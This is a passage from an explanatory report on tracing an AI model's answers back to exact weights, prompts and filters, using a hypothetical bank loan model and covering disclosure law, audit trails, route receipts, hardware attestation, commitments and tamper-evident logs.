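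These reasons apply to some facts much more than others. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used. A competitor could learn a little about the release schedule from the date, but it probably wouldn't help anyone defeat a filter. Customers and regulators need the date to connect a complaint with a version.

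Whether to name a base model is harder to decide. If the base is open-weight, attackers who know its name can practise on their own copy and then try the same attack on the derivative. But customers need the name to know whether a warning about the base applies to them, and the secret may not last, as Cursor found within a few hours. Fear of embarrassment or of losing customers is a much weaker reason for secrecy, particularly when those customers have their own rules about suppliers. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor stayed silent because of its image as a research company and the politics of using a Chinese model, but this is the outlet's inference, and Cursor did not admit it.

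Existing law gives different audiences different amounts of detail. Under the AI Act, authorities can request the full technical documentation of a general-purpose model, businesses that build on the model get a shorter account, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

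Confidential disclosure to an auditor works in a similar way. The bank could show loan-1's full prompt, filters and logs to an auditor, who could publish only the conclusion, such as "the system in service on Friday used B8 and the prompt of 14 May". Applicants would learn what they needed without seeing the prompt. In the case of Reflection 70B, Artificial Analysis had access only to the endpoint. An auditor with access to the server in September could have checked whether it was loading Llama weights or forwarding requests elsewhere.

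The public would still have to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for fees or future access. A regulator could reduce that problem by choosing the auditor and setting the questions. The auditor also needs records made at the time, and the people affected have to be told the conclusion. Moonshot's partnership with Cursor meant that at least one outside company could have known where Composer 2 came from, but that didn't help customers who hadn't been told.

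For most services, the developer could reasonably publish the version, the base model and the dates of changes, and show prompts, filters and training details to an auditor in confidence. A developer who wants to withhold something from the auditor should have to explain what harm disclosing it would do.

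## What record would connect one answer to the model's development history?

The bank could keep records that tie one refusal to an exact set of weights, though current law doesn't require it to. Each record would have to contain a value, usually a hash, that identifies the next record.

### Tracing one Friday refusal

Suppose the bank refused an application at 2.10 pm on Friday and the applicant asks what made the decision. An investigator with complete records would work backwards:

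1. Find the request record. It contains the hash of a manifest that describes the served system.
2. Open the manifest. It lists B8, Tuesday's system prompt, the filters, the routing rules and the settings.
3. Compare the manifest's hash for the weights with the one the server measured as it loaded them.
4. Find the quantization record whose output has that hash. Its input is B.
5. Find the fine-tuning record whose output is B. Its inputs are the loan files and A.
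6. Check A's hash against the developer's signed release to establish the revision.

The table gives a realistic strength for each record. "Asserted" means that someone wrote the information down and nothing else supports it.

| Record | Main fields | Leads to | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | ID, time, name requested, hashes of the full input, the model's output and the final answer | Manifest, by hash | Input and output attested, the rest signed by the bank |
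| Served-system manifest | Hashes of weights, prompt, filters, routing rules and tokenizer; settings; software versions; start and end times | B8, by hash | Signed by the bank |
| Loaded weights | Server, software measurement, hash of the file loaded | B8, by hash | Attested |
| Quantization | Tool, version, settings, hashes of input and output | B, by hash | Signed by the bank, and repeatable |
| Fine-tuning | Hashes of loan files, code, settings, parent and output | A, by hash | Signed by the training platform |
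| Parent checkpoint | Name, revision, file hash, description of training data | End of the chain | File hash signed by the developer, description asserted |

The bank can now tell the applicant that B8 drafted the refusal under Tuesday's prompt and that no filter altered it. It also knows that the warning about A's training data is relevant to B8. Starting from A's hash, the bank can find B, B8 and every applicant whose request reached B or B8. It would need to do this before contacting people affected by the corrupt data.

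Designs for proving model answers cryptographically cover a similarly broad list of components. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) calls hashes of the weights "necessary and not sufficient", and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) also covers templates and any hidden text that the operator inserts. Everything except the weights is small, so each *FlashProve-Next* proof includes all the other components in full.

The bank should also keep more than one copy of each record. The *SLAI T-Rex* team stores every manifest both beside the files it describes and in a central registry, so one copy remains if the registry fails.

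### Breaking one link at a time

Many logs record the time of each request but not its manifest. The investigator then has to work out which manifest was in use at 2.10 pm. If nobody recorded when B8 was deployed, the bank can show that B and B8 both ran on Friday, but not which of them refused the applicant. Replaying the application on both would give only a probability. Storing the manifest's hash in every request record avoids this problem.

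Now suppose the server's log identifies the weights only by the alias "loan-1", and the server doesn't hash the file. The records for A, B and B8 are intact, but nothing connects any of them to the refusal, so the bank can't conclude that Monday's audit or the developer's warning applies to it. A dated history of the alias would help, but it would be only the bank's assertion. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, treats logs without a usable link to the system's version as a gap in their own right.

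An unrecorded filter change is more dangerous because the chain still looks complete. Suppose someone tightened a filter on Thursday so that it turns approvals for people with irregular income into refusals, but the manifest still lists the old filter. Every hash of the weights matches, so the investigator attributes a refusal to B8, which had drafted an approval. Comparing the attested output with the final answer would expose the difference. The bank could also make the error less likely by having the server build the manifest from the components it loads, instead of relying on engineers to update it.

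Each gap further back limits a different conclusion. Without a measurement of the loaded weights, the bank can show only which weights it meant to run. Without the quantization record, it can't link B8 to B unless it repeats the quantization and gets the same hash. If the fine-tuning record is missing, the bank still knows that B8 came from B, but not which loan files were used to fine-tune B. An ancestry test might point to A, though probably not to a particular revision. If the fine-tuning record names A without its hash or revision, the bank can't tell whether a warning about one revision applies to its copy.

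In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) classifies a claim that every action in a period followed a stated policy as supported, contradicted or undecidable. One proven exception contradicts the claim even if other records are missing, but supporting it requires evidence about every action. If the bank claims that B handled all of Friday's applications, one reliable record of B8 answering disproves the claim. To support it, the bank would need evidence that the log contains every application. Zhao also recommends fixing the policy, the period, the required records, their authors and the decision rule before reaching a verdict.

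### Route receipts

A route receipt describes how a service handled one request. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a standard format for these receipts, which a provider could return with an answer or keep in its logs. Each receipt records whether another model took over, whether a safety system intervened, roughly where processing took place, and whether the answer was complete. Optional fields cover tools, reasoning effort and the model that the requested name resolved to.

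Schmalbach's fictional example is a legal company whose system overlooks an exception in a contract. The receipt shows that no fallback occurred, that the company got the service tier it requested, and that the alias resolved to a version dated 18 April, although the company had tested a version from 2 March. Engineers still have to find the cause, but they can rule out several explanations and rerun the request on the older version. It helps that the receipt explicitly records that no fallback occurred, because an empty field could also mean that nobody logged one.

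The proposed format doesn't require enough information to support the loan-1 trace on its own. The resolved model is optional, so a valid receipt could mark the name as a moving alias without identifying the model it pointed to. The format has no standard field for a hash of the weights or for a signature, although a provider could add them as extensions. A signature would help only partly. *AEX* (2026) describes a way to sign the link between a request and its answer, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt.

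In April 2026, Schmalbach examined documentation for eight platforms and serving tools. Several exposed parts of a receipt, such as the service tier, but none documented a portable record of the full route for each answer. The survey didn't measure how often aliases change or fallbacks occur.

### Audit trails

Ojewale and colleagues propose logging a model's history from the choice of a base model to incidents after release. Each entry records the event's time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An investigator can filter by these identifiers to put training runs, tests and configuration changes in order.

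The trail includes human decisions, which a receipt does not. An approval event records who authorised a change, why, and under what conditions. A waiver records permission to depart from a normal control. The trail can also contain an "attestation", which here means a person's statement, such as one about a dataset's licence, rather than a hardware report.

For loan-1, the trail could show that the risk committee approved B for all branches but never approved B8. An organisation could also require an approval event before any deployment. The log would then show that the engineer's switch breached procedure, even if B8 made better decisions than B.

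Companies can connect their trails without sharing everything. A's developer could publish a signed pointer to an entry in its log, along with a few harmless fields such as a version and a hash. The bank's auditor could then check the link without seeing A's training data. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of the system, but they leave it to future work to study how auditors use such trails. They also note that a trail shows the order of events, not their causes.

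### PAL\*M

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies hardware attestation to both model development and use. The system runs each operation inside a trusted execution environment, hashes its inputs and outputs, and has the hardware sign the result. It covers data preparation, training, fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation and answers.

These proofs connect wherever one operation's output is another's input. For loan-1, the fine-tuning proof would contain the hashes of A, the loan files and B. The quantization proof would link B to B8, an evaluation proof would link B8 to a test score, and an inference proof would link B8 to the application and the answer.

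Training programs often read large datasets from disk in random order, which makes ordinary hashing awkward because the result depends on the order. PAL\*M instead multiplies together a hash for each record:

$$\mathrm{MSH}(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q,$$

where $d_i$ is a record, *i* is its position in the dataset and *q* is a large prime. The product is the same whatever order the program reads the records in, but it changes if someone replaces or relabels one.

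This would have exposed the contractor who secretly trained B on the excluded branch's files, because the extra files would have changed the dataset's hash. It would have worked only if the bank had checked that the attested software was a training program that accurately recorded the data it used.

PAL\*M assumes that an attacker may control the host machine, its disks and the network. Verifiers must trust Intel's processor and its accompanying security software, NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor, and the reference values they use to recognise approved software and hardware. Like KNOX, the design excludes physical attacks, so it has the same weakness if the bank owns the machine. It also excludes denial of service and relies on other defences against side channels, which leak secrets through signs such as timing. A formal verification tool confirmed the protocol's security under these assumptions.

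The table gives the measured cost for Llama 3.1 8B. The fine-tuning and evaluation figures are for data read from disk during the run.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Overhead as a share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes | 1.4% |
| Quantization | 773.8 seconds | 812.9 seconds | 4.8% |
| Evaluation on MMLU | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 11.2% |
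| Single inference | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 66.4% |
| Session of 50 questions | 227.0 seconds | 256.2 seconds | 11.4% |

The abstract reports overhead below 11% for common operations, but two of these figures are slightly higher. The percentages are shares of the total time, including the overhead. Compared with the original time, the session took 12.8% longer and the single inference took almost three times as long. Both runs being compared used a trusted execution environment, so these figures exclude the overhead of the environment itself.

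Most of the extra time for a single inference went into hashing. Proving 1,000 applications a day separately would add about eight hours of computing for the bank. A session spreads the extra time over many answers, but it gives the model the earlier questions and answers as context, so the bank couldn't put unrelated applicants in one session without mixing their information. Hashing the weights once per run, as KNOX does, would suit loan-1 better.

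The bank could also run an application several times and keep only the attested answer it preferred. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish random challenges that soon expire, or accept only proofs that include the session's history.

PAL\*M couldn't yet cover the whole chain. The largest model trained from scratch in the experiments was GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and proofs for training spread across many machines remain future work. Anyone checking A's history would therefore still have to trust its developer's account. The inference proof also has no separate entry for filters or routing, although it would cover a filter built into the measured software.

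### Combining the proposals

| | Route receipt | Audit trail | PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | One request | Changes and approvals | Inputs and outputs of an operation |
| Identity of the weights | A name, if the provider includes it | An assigned identifier, sometimes with a checksum | A hash |
| Filters and routing | Safety interventions and fallbacks, in outline | Logged changes | No separate entry |
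| Approvals | No | Yes | No |
| Whom the reader must trust | The provider | The organisation that keeps the log | The hardware makers and whoever checked the software |

For loan-1, the bank could combine all three proposals. The applicant would start with the receipt, which could hold the manifest's hash in an added field. The audit trail would store the manifest and the approvals, and attested hashes would connect the answer to B8, B and A. The proposals don't share a format, so the bank would have to define these connections itself.

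### Storage and delay

A request record made mostly of hashes is small. At 2 kilobytes per record, 1,000 applications a day would take up 2 megabytes a day. Evidence about the model's calculations takes more space. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing hosted models, estimates about 1 kilobyte per token even for the largest open-source models. If each of the bank's answers had 500 tokens, six months of this evidence would take up about 90 gigabytes, which is affordable. A host that generated a trillion tokens a day would need a petabyte a day.

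In this method, the auditor checks a random selection of requests and asks for proof immediately after receiving each answer, so a host might delete most of the detailed evidence quickly. Deleting it saves space, and the random audits can still catch widespread cheating, but this wouldn't help an applicant who complained three months later. The bank also has to keep B8 and the prompt, not just their hashes, because nobody can replay an application from a hash.

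Writing the record safely also takes time. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured signed records of policy decisions on one Apple computer. When the software didn't wait for the disk, it handled about 27,000 requests a second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds, but a crash could erase the latest records. Waiting for the disk to confirm each record raised the delay to 16 milliseconds and cut throughput to about 240 requests a second. That slowdown would hardly affect the bank, but a large host would need many separate logs or have to accept some risk of losing records.

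### Private data and secret settings

Loan applications contain sensitive information, so the bank might prefer to log only their hashes. This protects long, unpredictable texts but not short ones. If a record contains the hash of either "approve" or "decline", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Beshane gives the same warning about fields with few possible values.

A commitment, like the one a host publishes for its weights in a zero-knowledge proof, solves this by adding a random number:

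$$c = \mathrm{Commit}(m; \rho),$$

where *m* is the text and *ρ* is the random number. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) requires such a scheme to be hiding (*c* reveals nothing about the text) and binding (nobody can feasibly open the same *c* to a different text later). The bank could give the applicant the text and the random number for their own case. The applicant could then prove what the record contained, even if the bank later deleted its copy. If everyone deletes the text and the number, the applicant's privacy is safe, but the commitment no longer proves anything useful.

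The bank could also encrypt full records and disclose individual ones when necessary, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes for AI agents. That preserves more evidence, but whoever holds the keys can read it.

The bank could commit to its prompt and filters in the same way when it deployed them, and open the commitments only to an auditor or regulator. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes this use. After a complaint, the bank couldn't then show the auditor a milder prompt in place of the one it had committed to. The auditor would still need attestation or a cryptographic proof that the server had used the committed prompt.

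Schmalbach handles secrecy by showing different fields to users, developers, administrators and auditors. A receipt must list what the provider removed and give a reason, such as security or trade secrets. But the format allows "redacted" or "unknown" for nearly every informative required field. A provider could issue a valid receipt with little more than an identifier and a time, so a regulator or customer would have to specify which facts the provider may not hide.

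### Logs written by the party under investigation

The bank writes most of these records and might have reason to change them. Audit trails usually guard against this with a hash chain. Each entry's hash depends on everything before it, as in a TPM's registers, so changing one entry changes every later hash. Ojewale and colleagues overstate what a plain chain can do when they write that replaying the chain shows that nobody has altered or truncated the log. *PerceptFence* (2026), which uses one to log decisions about screen sharing, notes that its check still passes if someone deletes the latest entries or empties the log. The bank could also change an old entry and recalculate all the hashes after it.

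An outside party can prevent most of this by regularly storing a copy of the latest hash. If a regulator held Friday's 3 pm hash, the bank couldn't rewrite the 2.10 pm refusal without creating a mismatch. The bank could still change entries made since the last copy. It could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to applicants, who would notice only if they compared what they had been shown with what the regulator held.

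Signatures and chains cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao proposes comparing the log with one kept by someone else. In Zhao's constructed example, an AI agent logs the emails it sends, and a mail gateway separately records every delivery. For loan-1, the investigator could compare the request log with the applications that branches submitted and the letters that applicants received. If the branches sent 412 applications on Friday and the log contains 409, three are missing. The letters are better evidence because the branches also belong to the bank. If each applicant were given a signed receipt, they could later demand the matching record.

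The bank could also let attested software write the log. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) proposes this for gateways, the intermediaries that choose a host and then record why they chose it. The software runs in a protected environment, checks each route against what the customer allowed, and signs an account of the completed request. The prototype has handled only 30 live requests, each with a single route, so nobody has tested whether it can record fallbacks on a live service. The software doesn't record requests that bypass it, and any hosts beyond the gateway still report their own model names.
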